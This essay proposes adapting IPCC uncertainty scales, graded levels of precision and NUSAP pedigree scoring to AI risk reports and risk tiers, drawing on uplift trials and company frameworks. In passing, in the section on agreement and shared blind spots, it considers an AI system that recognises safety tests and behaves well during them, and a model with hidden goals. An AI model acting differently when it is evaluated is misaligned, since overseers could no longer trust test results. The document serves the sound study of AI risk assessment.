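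The IPCC used the 2010 note again for its Sixth Assessment. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, points out that the IPCC had not updated the scheme despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The 2024 history called for new guidance in the Seventh Assessment. But Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026), in *Background material*, a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February, still cite the 2010 note as the IPCC's uncertainty guidance. The IPCC (2026) has already scheduled expert review of the first formal draft of the Seventh Assessment's climate science volume for August to October.

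### How authors arrive at confidence

A team of IPCC authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and a finding's cell affects what the team may report about it. The table below shows the rules from Mastrandrea and colleagues on this grid.

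| Agreement | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low | Evidence and agreement ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises towards the top right of the grid, but no formula converts a cell into a level, so two teams could give different levels to findings in the same cell. If a team can't assign a level, it reports its evidence and agreement ratings instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". In every case, the chapter must include what the IPCC calls a traceable account, explaining how the team judged the evidence and agreement.

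Three cells have no explicit rule, including the one in the centre. This matters little to a climate scientist with robust evidence, but many findings about a new AI model would probably fall in or near those cells.

Low confidence in a finding does not mean that the finding is probably false. Scientists who have low confidence that a glacier will collapse may also have low confidence that it won't. Likelihood is different, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, so if one is likely, the other must be unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting them.

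### The likelihood words

Authors who can put a probability on a finding may use these words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
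| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use the starred terms when appropriate. Most of the ranges overlap, so an event described as "unlikely" might have a probability of 30% or of one in a billion. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When they have enough information, they should give a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, instead of a word.

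The guidance also restricts when authors may state a likelihood. They should generally do so only if they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and they then need not state that confidence. A reader who sees only "very likely" can therefore assume that the evidence is strong. If the authors have less confidence, they must say so. This rule is part of a longer list that matches six levels of precision to what the authors know.

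Defining likelihood terms would settle some arguments about AI risk reports, because readers would no longer have to guess what the words meant. Suppose Anthropic had used the IPCC's definitions when it called undetected pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and had called its safeguards "likely" to work instead of "somewhat likely". The chance that such misalignment exists and goes unmitigated would then be between zero and 3.4% (0.10 × 0.34). That range would be too wide to show whether the risk was below a limit of 1%.

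### What readers take the words to mean

People may not interpret a word the way a table defines it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the intended probabilities. Their estimates differed substantially from the official ranges, even when they could consult the IPCC's table.

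Budescu and colleagues then ran a larger version in 24 countries and 17 languages, published in 2014 as *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. Members of the public again read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Compared with the IPCC's usual format, printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought people's answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was much the same across countries and languages, which suggests that the cause is not specific to English.

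The improvement was only partial, but printing a range takes almost no effort. For AI, the words at the bottom of the scale matter most, and a pull towards 50% would make readers overestimate small risks. A person who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% when the company means 1% overestimates the risk by a factor of 25. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. "Very unlikely" could therefore suggest one probability for a service outage and another for a pandemic.

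### Sea-level rise beyond the likely range

Sea level rise was hard to express on these scales. In 2021, the Sixth Assessment Report projected that, if emissions were very high, the sea would likely rise 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 average by 2100. It also said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. It assigned only low confidence to these higher figures.

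As the 2024 history explains, the likely range includes only physical processes on which there was at least medium agreement. The higher figures also include several on which agreement was low: floating ice shelves around Antarctica might break up earlier than expected, ice sheets and cliffs there might become unstable abruptly and over wide areas, and Greenland might lose ice faster than projected.

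Someone designing a flood barrier to last until 2100 cannot treat 1.01 metres as a maximum. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the chance that the true figure lies outside the range could be as high as one in three, even if the models behind it are right. If the models have left out an important process, the chance could be higher. The low-confidence figure indicates how much higher the sea might rise in that case. It has no probability attached, so it would be a mistake to read "low confidence" as "improbable".

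The IPCC report put the low-confidence projections, including the 2-metre figure, beside the likely ones in important figures and tables, including in the summary for policymakers. Few officials would have seen them in the technical chapters alone. The report also showed when the sea might reach a given height, since planners often find a range of dates more useful than a range of heights. The working group on impacts then used the projections to examine which coastal defences would fail and in what order a city might add new ones. A city can't calculate the best height for a wall without a probability, but it can build foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later and monitor the ice for warning signs.

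They also departed from the usual practice under the 2010 guidance, which is to give a likelihood only when confidence is high. They had only medium confidence in the likely range, and said so beside the projection. This seems to have been the right choice, because the likelihood gave planners the best available estimate and the confidence level kept it from looking firmer than it was.

OpenAI made a similar kind of statement when it said it could not rule out that GPT-5 had crossed its biological threshold. But the IPCC gave readers more information, because it named the processes that might cause the extreme outcome and said how large the rise would be and by when. An AI company could likewise describe the pathway to harm, the harm's possible scale and the evidence that would make the pathway more or less credible, even if it could not give a probability.

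### Can an event be extremely likely with low confidence?

Some critics think the two scales don't make sense together, because a likelihood already contains a level of confidence. To them, "extremely likely, low confidence" is a contradiction. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance of rain but says she has very low confidence in the forecast, her listeners will wonder how she can be nearly certain about something she hardly understands. The critics raised this objection in 2005, when climate scientists were debating a similar division for the Fourth Assessment.

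The critics saw a practical problem with less extreme probabilities too, because an analyst given a probability of 30% with low confidence has no rule for using it. A chart in the IPCC's 2001 report had already caused this problem. It showed a range for each of the main influences on the planet's energy balance, along with a "level of scientific understanding", which was very low for most of them. The report stated that the ranges had no statistical basis, so an analyst could not tell how much weight to give them.

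The critics predicted that authors would respond by leaving out low-confidence findings. Policymakers would then learn most about the subjects scientists understood best and too little about those with the deepest uncertainty.

*Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) replies to the charge of contradiction. It uses several sets of probabilities, each inside the next, rather than the single set behind an interval probability. The smallest set contains the probabilities that experts find most plausible, and each larger set adds others that they find less plausible but are not ready to dismiss. A likelihood statement holds at a given level of confidence if every probability in the set for that level agrees with it. Larger sets go with higher confidence because a statement that holds across more probabilities is less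 likely to need revising.

The forecaster's two claims are then compatible. Suppose her best weather models all give at least a 99% chance of rain, but some older models, which she can't quite dismiss, give as little as 60%. She can say with low confidence that rain is virtually certain, but she can say with high confidence only that it is more likely than not. She has to choose between the more precise statement and the one she is more confident in.

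The same approach can be applied to a risk tier. Suppose a company's experts draw up three sets of probabilities for a catastrophe from one model, using these invented figures:

| Confidence level | Range of yearly probabilities | Narrowest IPCC term that fits | Below a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% to 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Yes |
| Medium | 0.1% to 0.9% | Exceptionally unlikely | Yes |
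| High | 0.01% to 3% | Extremely unlikely | Not established |

The company could correctly call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely (medium confidence)" or "extremely unlikely (high confidence)". The model's tier depends on how much confidence the rule requires. In Hill's decision theory, which underlies this proposal, the required confidence rises with the stakes. The company might accept medium confidence for a trial with 50 employees but require high confidence before releasing the model to the public. The same evidence would then put the model in the lower tier for the trial and the higher tier for release.

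In these terms, precautionary placement means that the company puts the model in the higher tier because it can't claim with enough confidence that the risk is below the limit. The company doesn't have to claim that the risk is above the limit.

I think a harder problem is how to draw the sets.

IPCC authors judge confidence from evidence and agreement without specifying sets of probabilities, and their grid doesn't determine how wide the high-confidence set should be. Two teams could therefore both claim high confidence while allowing for very different amounts of doubt. A company that wanted a lower tier would have reason to keep its high-confidence set narrow, so an outsider would need to see which possibilities it had excluded and why.

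The prediction about omissions was only partly right. According to the 2024 history, the Fifth Assessment included far more low-confidence findings that mattered for decisions than the Fourth had, and the sea-level projections continued the trend. But *Reframing climate change assessments around risk* (Weaver, Moss and colleagues, 2017) argues that climate assessments have traditionally concentrated on mature areas of science, and cites evidence that they have understated potential effects more often than overstated them. Authors can evidently report low-confidence findings under the scheme, but they have to make a deliberate effort. An AI company has more reason than a climate scientist to leave such findings out, because they could delay a product. A tier system using the two scales would therefore need to require companies to report any credible route to catastrophe, however low their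 confidence in it.

### Too coarse for catastrophes

The IPCC's lowest likelihood class, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, which is too wide a range for the most serious AI risks. The British nuclear limits and the American aviation limit all fall within it. For an event that would kill a million people, a 1% chance means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one.

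Small probabilities also add up. If a company had 20 models, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 17% (1 − 0.991²⁰). But if the company assessed its models one at a time, it could rate a catastrophe from each as "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's lowest likelihood category.

Weaver and colleagues make a similar complaint about climate assessments. They write that in fields such as nuclear safety, air travel and reinsurance, a 33% chance would be very high, and typical thresholds are 1%, 0.1% or lower. The IPCC designed its likelihood terms to describe scientific findings, for which the difference between 66% and 90% matters a lot, but a safety regulator mostly needs to distinguish between low probabilities.

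Weak evidence is a bigger obstacle than the lack of likelihood terms for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Such terms would be easy to add, and authors who have good numbers can already give them directly, but an assessor who can't tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 3% has no basis for choosing between finer classes. If a likelihood requires high confidence, most AI catastrophes would not get one. Assessors would have to report a level of confidence, or only ratings of evidence and agreement. That would be more honest than inventing a probability, but it could not show whether a model was above or below a numerical risk threshold. The two scales therefore fit more naturally with capability thresholds, where assessors would grade the finding that a model can or cannot do something.

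Companies could also rate the parts of a threat model separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors consider grading cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. A company might have low confidence in its view of whether a model has hidden goals, but high confidence that a model with its access could do serious damage if it had such goals. A single rating for the whole risk would hide the company's high confidence in the second finding.

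### A much smaller literature

IPCC authors mostly assess other people's published research. According to Skea and colleagues, about as many new climate studies now appear each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined. Outside experts review the drafts, authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) record that about 650 people attended the first joint meeting of authors for the Seventh Assessment.

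Nothing comparable in size to the IPCC's assessments exists for an individual AI model. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on general-purpose AI, but it cannot assess in detail a model that its developer has not released. Much of the evidence about such a model comes from the developer, and outsiders may never see it, as with the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. An IPCC-style traceable account would lose much of its value if readers couldn't see the evidence behind it.

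AI companies also have less time. An IPCC report can take three or four years to produce, while Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every few months. By the time researchers had published many studies of one model, its developer would probably have replaced it.

Assessors could still grade a small body of evidence if they were strict about what counts as robust. Skea and colleagues recommend looking at GRADE, a system from medicine in which reviewers usually check evidence for five weaknesses: bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective publication. Indirectness and selective publication are especially relevant to AI, because a benchmark score is indirect evidence about real attacks and a company can choose which results to publish. Under rules like these, a company could run hundreds of its own tests and still have only limited evidence that a model was safe.

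### Agreement and shared blind spots

Agreement strengthens a finding only if the people who agree could have reached different conclusions. Climate scientists in different countries use different instruments and models, and the IPCC's guidance treats evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines. A company's safety staff may all rely on the same tests, threat model and assumptions about what an AI system can hide. If the system recognises those tests and behaves well during them, everyone who reads the results could agree on the same wrong conclusion.

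The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers is a milder example. Before the company found it, staff might well have agreed that the classifiers were working, and test results might have seemed to support that view. On the IPCC's grid, that agreement and evidence could have justified high confidence. Asking more staff would not have helped, but having someone check the classifiers in use might have.

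Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the group talks. An AI company could easily do this, and could publish the spread of first judgements with the final one. Recording first judgements would be particularly useful for a rating such as "very low", which staff may be inclined to carry over from one report to the next.

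The IPCC's scale would also reveal disagreement between a company and outside reviewers. Anthropic could have kept its "very low" rating for automated research after METR found the case for that rating inadequate, but it would have struggled to claim high agreement. This works only if the rules count outsiders' opinions. Otherwise, a company could measure agreement among its own employees and ignore METR.

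The scheme's most useful feature for AI may be its rule for omitting confidence levels. The IPCC normally leaves the level out only when confidence is high or very high, so readers know what a missing level means. A regulator could apply the same rule to risk tiers and require companies to mark every placement made with less than high confidence. Astra's Critical label could then appear unmarked, while GPT-5's High label would read "High (precautionary, low confidence that the model has crossed the threshold)". Both models would keep their tiers and safeguards, but outsiders could tell a confident placement from a precautionary one.

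## Stating only as much precision as the evidence supports

A confidence rating helps readers judge how far to trust a finding, but the finding may be more precise than the evidence supports. A company might attach "low confidence" to a probability of 1.2% when all it knows is that a model makes harm more likely. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) is one of the critiques of pairing likelihood with confidence, and it proposes changing the finding instead. An assessor defines the quantity, starts at the most precise of six levels and moves down until the evidence supports the statement.

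### The six levels

The top level is a full probability distribution. To use it, the assessor must defend its 5th and 95th percentiles against the possibility that some process or assumption could push them much further apart. The true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first and a 5% chance of exceeding the second. The assessor must also explain why the distribution has the shape it does. An assessor who can defend the percentiles but not the shape drops to a lower level and gives only bounds.

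Bounds consist of only the two percentiles. The true value should fall outside them about 10% of the time, "not too much more, not too much less", so an assessor who gives huge ranges to be safe is also miscalibrated. If the bounds depend on whether something surprising happens, the assessor can give one pair for each case.

An assessor who doubts the bounds can try giving an order of magnitude, which might mean a value known to within a factor of ten. This level is appropriate if the estimate stays in the same category when the assumptions vary. If it doesn't, the assessor can move to the next level, expected direction, and state whether the quantity will rise, fall or stay the same. The arguments for that direction must be significantly stronger than those against it, and the assessor has to describe what could reverse it.

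When the arguments are closer to equal, the direction is ambiguous, and the assessor sets out both sides and the uncertainties that could make one side stronger. The bottom level, effective ignorance, is for cases where the arguments for any change are "so weak as to stretch plausibility". An assessor may know a lot about a subject and still be effectively ignorant about how one part of it will change.

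Whichever level the assessor chooses, they must write down their reasons. These reasons matter a lot when choosing between expected and ambiguous direction, because Kandlikar and colleagues set no numerical cut-off between the two. They argue that an assessor at this level doesn't know enough to apply one.

### Energy balance, warming and the monsoon

Their first example is the IPCC's 2001 chart of influences on the planet's energy balance. Scientists understood greenhouse gases well enough to give a full probability distribution for their effect. They understood sulphate particles less well, and giving a distribution for these would have meant "creating information where it does not exist". The IPCC could have given bounds if it could explain why the true value was unlikely to lie much outside them. Failing that, it could have tried to estimate an order of magnitude, and if even that was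 not possible, it could still have said that sulphates probably cool the planet.

The chart's range for mineral dust ran from cooling to warming. Like most of the ranges on the chart, it looked like a pair of bounds, but an assessor could not have justified it by answering the questions required before giving bounds. Kandlikar and colleagues suggest calling the direction of dust's effect ambiguous and explaining the evidence on each side.

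The second example compares two forecasts that other researchers had both called "likely". One was that human activity would warm the planet by 0.1 to 0.2 °C per decade over the next few decades, under a particular emissions scenario. The other was that greenhouse gases would increase rainfall in the Asian monsoon.

Assessors could say more about climate change than the word "likely" conveys. Several models had estimated the warming, so assessors could draw a distribution from the spread of results. If they could not defend the distribution, they could give bounds, or an order of magnitude of 0.03 to 0.3 °C per decade. If they could not defend those either, they could still say that temperatures would rise. For the South Asian monsoon, models gave anything from a 20% fall in rainfall to a 20% rise by 2100, which suggests that the direction is ambiguous. The range for Southeast Asia, from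 a 5% fall to a 15% rise, leans towards an increase, so an assessor who trusted the models might argue that rainfall there should be expected to rise.

### What the IPCC kept

The IPCC included a version of the scheme in its 2005 guidance but reversed the order, so that authors started with the vaguest statement and became as precise as they could. The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues keeps the list, labelled A to F: ambiguous direction, expected direction, order of magnitude, range, probability of an event, and full distribution. The separate entry for the probability of an event is useful for AI because assessors often want to know whether something will happen at all.

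Effective ignorance has no category of its own. Category A covers both quantities whose direction is ambiguous and those whose causes are poorly known or impossible to measure. A reader who sees only that category can't tell whether there are good arguments on both sides or no good arguments at all.

In the 2010 guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also weakened the IPCC's 2005 instruction that authors who were not confident in a range should step down to a less precise approach. The new guidance let authors keep the range and attach a confidence level to it. It also attached confidence to directions and orders of magnitude, which brought back the pairing that Kandlikar and colleagues wanted to avoid. The pairing does less harm at these less precise levels, because "raises novice success, medium confidence" contains no exact probability that the confidence rating could contradict.

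### The levels as findings about AI

A suitable quantity for an AI model is the factor by which it multiplies a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, compared with using the internet alone. The findings below are invented.

| Level | Finding | Tier rules that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Probably doubles success, with a 5% chance of more than tripling it | Any numerical limit, including a limit on the chance of a large increase |
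| Bounds | Multiplies success by between 1.2 and 2.5 | A numerical limit outside the range, or inside it if the rule specifies which end counts |
| Order of magnitude | Multiplies success by roughly ten | A numerical limit far from ten, such as two or 100 |
| Expected direction | Raises novice success, size unknown | A rule triggered by any credible increase |
| Ambiguous direction | May help by explaining steps or hinder by giving wrong ones | A rule triggered unless the developer can rule out an increase |
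| Effective ignorance | No sound basis for predicting the effect | A rule with a default tier for unknown risks |

An assessor cannot apply a numerical threshold to a statement that gives only the direction of an effect, because "raises novice success" is true of both a 1% increase and a hundredfold one. If the estimate is a range, the tier can depend on which bound the assessor uses. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor may use the upper bound of a harm's probability, while one who wants to minimise regulatory requirements may use the lower.

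Some companies already define thresholds by whether risk increases, without specifying by how much. Google DeepMind describes its Critical Capability Levels as points where models without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this wording 0% for stating risk tolerance in numbers. The score is fair, because a company can choose an exact limit even when it can't measure the risk exactly. But the company would then need a second rule for findings too vague to compare with the limit.

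A rule triggered by any credible increase in risk would catch almost every capable model, since even a good textbook helps novices a little. OpenAI's High threshold avoids this by requiring "meaningful" help, but that again requires a judgment about how large the increase is. It must also be clear whether the rule applies when the direction of the effect is ambiguous, since in those cases there is by definition a plausible argument for an increase.

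Kandlikar and colleagues advise assessors to skip the direction levels for quantities that cannot be negative. A probability of catastrophe is one such quantity, so an assessor who can't give even its order of magnitude has to report effective ignorance. The direction levels still apply when the question is how much a model changes the risk from some baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use inconsistent baselines for this "marginal risk".

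The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a small trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. A model could help novices more than the internet does but no more than Kimi K3 does, so a claim that a model gives more help is incomplete without its baseline. The difference in the trial was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work, so it would be weak support even for a claim about which model helps more.

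### A laboratory trial at several levels

The largest trial of this kind shows how hard it can be to choose a level. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models as well as the internet completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

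Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

From the main result alone, an assessor could call the direction ambiguous. From the pooled analysis, they could report either an expected increase or bounds of 0.74 and 2.62. These bounds leave the direction open but make a tripling unlikely, so a rule with a limit of three could use them. A rule triggered by any credible increase would need the 85.5% figure instead. Because the levels do not form a strict order, an assessor who can support both a direction and bounds should report both.

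The bounds apply to the models and novices of mid-2025. The effect might be larger for a model released in late 2026, since the model may be better and its users more practised. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. For a current model, this trial probably supports at most "Raises novice success, size unknown".

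A computer-based study supports firmer bounds. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above one, so the direction of the effect is also clear. But the study measured accuracy on written and coding problems, and the review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A company therefore can't use 4.16 and its interval to estimate how much AI would help someone make a weapon.

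Many results, as reported, do not fit any level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises one exercise with 15 teams as "No significant uplift". That could mean the effect was small or that the exercise was too small to detect it. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. An assessor would have to turn such a result into bounds on the effect, or say that it does not establish the effect's direction.

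### False precision

Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, say that a report on uncertainty should be faithful and complete. A faithful report matches what the assessor believes about the uncertainty, and a complete one covers every significant source of it. A report that gives an exact probability is not faithful if the assessor believes that the evidence supports only a wide range.

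Overstating precision can change a decision. In one example, an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event is above 65%. Experts report 70%, so the official goes ahead. Had they given the range they believed, 60% to 80%, the official might have held back. The 1.2% average of the three experts' estimates creates the same problem.

Parker and Risbey partly blame the bodies that commission reports, which often demand one format for every finding. They would let assessors choose the format but require them to justify its precision. By that standard, the EU Code is right to let developers choose how to express a risk estimate, but it should also make them explain why they chose a single word over a range.

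Completeness is harder, because some outcomes will surprise everyone. Parker and Risbey argue that assessors can still recognise conditions that make surprises more likely: a complex system, limited knowledge of it, overconfidence, past surprises and new circumstances. At least four of these apply to advanced AI. An assessor who finds such conditions should usually widen the range or move to a less precise level. This partly allows for the unimagined events that worry Carpenter and colleagues, but only in the overall estimate.

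### Comparability and convenient vagueness

Kandlikar and colleagues expected critics to call their scheme inconsistent for using probabilities for some findings and words for others. They accepted that this makes findings harder to compare. If a company gives bounds for a model's cyber risk and only a direction for its biological risk, nobody can say which is larger. They replied that "we just do not know" may be more useful to policymakers than illusory precision. This argument is convincing where the numbers would be invented, but a regulator still has to decide which model to examine first. Jackson and colleagues want AI thresholds "rooted in measurable probabilities" so that people can test and defend them.

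Parker and Risbey recommend telling assessors which limits matter for the decision, such as a probability of one in 200. The assessors can then sort outcomes into those clearly above the limit, those clearly below it and those that might be on either side, and concentrate on the last group. A regulator could then compare findings even if they had different levels of precision. Two assessors might still choose different levels of precision for the same evidence, as they easily could with the laboratory trial, but their written reasons would show where they disagreed.

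A more serious objection for AI is that a developer may choose a vague statement because a number would be unwelcome. Anthropic's public report, for example, was vaguer than its private one about how much AI was speeding up its research, though not necessarily for this reason. Vagueness may even make a company seem more trustworthy. Kandlikar and colleagues cite experiments in which people found ambiguous sources that agreed with each other more credible than precise sources that disagreed.

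Whether developers are tempted to understate or overstate precision depends on how the tier rules treat vague findings. If a model stays in the lower tier until someone produces a number above the limit, its developer gains by not producing one. If a vague finding puts the model in the higher tier, the developer gains by claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

The faithfulness requirement forbids stating either more or less precision than the evidence supports. Parker and Risbey also suggest that assessors check for ranges that are too narrow by asking how surprised they would be if the true value were, say, 10% above the top of the range. A regulator could use the same check to uncover precision that a developer has left out. If a developer says it knows only the direction of an effect, the regulator can ask the developer's staff whether a hundredfold increase would surprise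 them. If it would, they have an upper bound in mind, which the developer should report and defend.

This check works best when staff answer before they know which tier each answer leads to. That conflicts with the advice to tell assessors the limits in advance, which suits climate scientists because they have no product waiting for approval. An AI company usually writes its own tier rules, so its staff already know the limits. An outside reviewer with access to the test data would therefore have to check whether the evidence supported a more precise statement.

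## Pedigree scores and the quality of evidence

To judge whether a company's evidence supports its numbers, an outside reviewer needs to know how the company produced them. A pedigree is a set of scores for how a number was produced and how well founded it is. It scores several aspects of the evidence separately, so readers can see which one is weak, whereas the IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as a whole, from limited to robust.

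### The five parts of a NUSAP entry

Pedigree scores come from NUSAP, a notation named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) describes the first three, which cover what scientists usually report. The numeral is a number written no more precisely than the evidence allows. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, notes in its guide to the method that "a million" does not mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The unit can include a date, as in 1983 dollars. The spread shows how far measurements or calculations vary, for example ±20% or "within a factor of two".

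Assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the number is, and can be expressed as a grade or a word such as "optimistic". Pedigree is the set of scores on which that judgement is based.

A measurement can have a small spread and still deserve a poor assessment. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, compare measurement to target shooting. A marksman with faulty sights may put every shot close together but far from the bullseye. In science the true value, unlike a bullseye, is usually hidden, so people have to judge a measurement's reliability from how it was made.

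Their example is a forecast from the 1980s that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over about 40 years. They rewrite it as 3 °C, ±50%, with a grade of 0.5. The quality of the theory, the quality of the data and acceptance by other scientists each score 2 out of 4, so the grade is (2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.5. On the acceptance scale, a 4 means that everyone except "cranks" accepts the result, and a 3 means that everyone except "rebels" does.

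### A pedigree matrix

Scorers use a pedigree matrix, a table that describes what each score means on each criterion. Different kinds of number need different criteria. PBL gives this one for data on pollution emissions, here in slightly shortened form:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Best practice in an established discipline | Independent measurements of the same quantity over a wide range |
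| 3 | Good fit | Field data, uncontrolled experiments, small direct samples | Reliable and common method, or best practice in a young discipline | Independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable method, limited agreement about its reliability | Measurements that are not independent, or a proxy |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect check |
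| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | No check |

The proxy score depends on what the number is used to measure. A benchmark result might earn a 4 as a measure of performance on that benchmark but only a 1 as a measure of risk. A company that uses the result to place a model in a tier should grade it as a measure of risk.

Several experts usually score each number. PBL shows their scores on a kite diagram, which has one axis for each criterion and a score of 0 at the centre. The area within the lowest scores is green, the band between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and everything outside the band is red. A large green area means that even the harshest scorers thought the number well founded. A wide amber band means that the experts disagreed, which an average score would not show. PBL's example shows six experts' scores for one input to TIMER, an energy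 model.

### How quality carries through a calculation

Risk estimates usually combine many numbers, so Costanza and colleagues propose rules for grading the result. When an analyst adds numbers, the total gets the average of their grades, weighted by the size of each number. When an analyst multiplies them, the product gets the lowest grade among them. The second rule is strict, but it makes sense for a chain of causes. If a company multiplies the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage per attack, but has only guessed the number of attackers, its estimate of the total damage is no more reliable than that guess.

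They also adjust the grade when two numbers are nearly equal. Subtracting one from the other can lower the grade by half, because small errors in each can exceed the difference. This matters for claims that a new model adds little risk compared with an older one, which rest on a small difference between two uncertain figures. But if the two numbers are independent estimates of the same quantity, their agreement can raise the grade by up to half.

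The rule for agreement is easy to misuse, as Costanza and colleagues' own example shows. They graded an earlier study of the annual value of an acre of Louisiana wetland. Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection came to about $170, with a grade of 0.6. The earlier study had question marks beside the value of keeping the wetland for possible future use, or of simply knowing that it exists. Costanza and colleagues entered $500 for this, based on studies of other areas, and gave it a grade of 0.2 and a data score of 0, which on their scale means a pure guess.

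The total rose to about $700, with a grade of 0.3. A second method, based on how much solar energy the wetland captures, also gave about $700, with a grade of 0.5. The study treated this agreement as corroboration and gave the average of the two methods a grade of 0.6, higher than either had alone. But the agreement depended on the $500, the least reliable number in the study. Without it, the first method gave only a quarter as much as the second.

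Lines of evidence about an AI model can also share a doubtful assumption. A regulator that adopted these rules could guard against this by allowing a higher grade for agreement only if the evidence still agreed without the weakest inputs.

### The diagnostic diagram

A weak input matters only if it affects the result, so the diagnostic diagram plots each input's strength against its influence. Strength is the sum of an input's pedigree scores divided by the highest possible sum. Influence is usually the input's share of the variance in the result, which an analyst can get from a Monte Carlo simulation. The inputs to investigate first are those with low strength and high influence. A strong input with high influence may reflect real variation, which more research would not remove.

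*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reports four case studies that used NUSAP. The researchers found that it worked for both complex models and fairly simple calculations, and that people could use it to examine a model's assumptions as well as its numbers. This is useful for AI threat models, where a doubtful assumption about how an attack would unfold may matter more than any single figure.

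The table below applies the diagram to an invented estimate of yearly deaths from biological attacks assisted by one AI model. The estimate multiplies four independent inputs. If an input is uncertain by a factor of *f*, its influence on the logarithm of the result is proportional to (ln *f*)².

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Share of variance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups that try | 3 | 10% | 0.2 |
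| Chance of success without AI | 10 | 43% | 0.2 |
| Increase in that chance from the model | 2 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 43% | 0.5 |

The chance of success without AI needs the most attention, because it strongly affects the estimate of deaths and little evidence supports it. Companies test how much the model increases that chance, but in this example the increase accounts for only 4% of the variance, so a larger trial would barely narrow the estimate. The trial could still change the model's tier if the company defines its tiers by capability.

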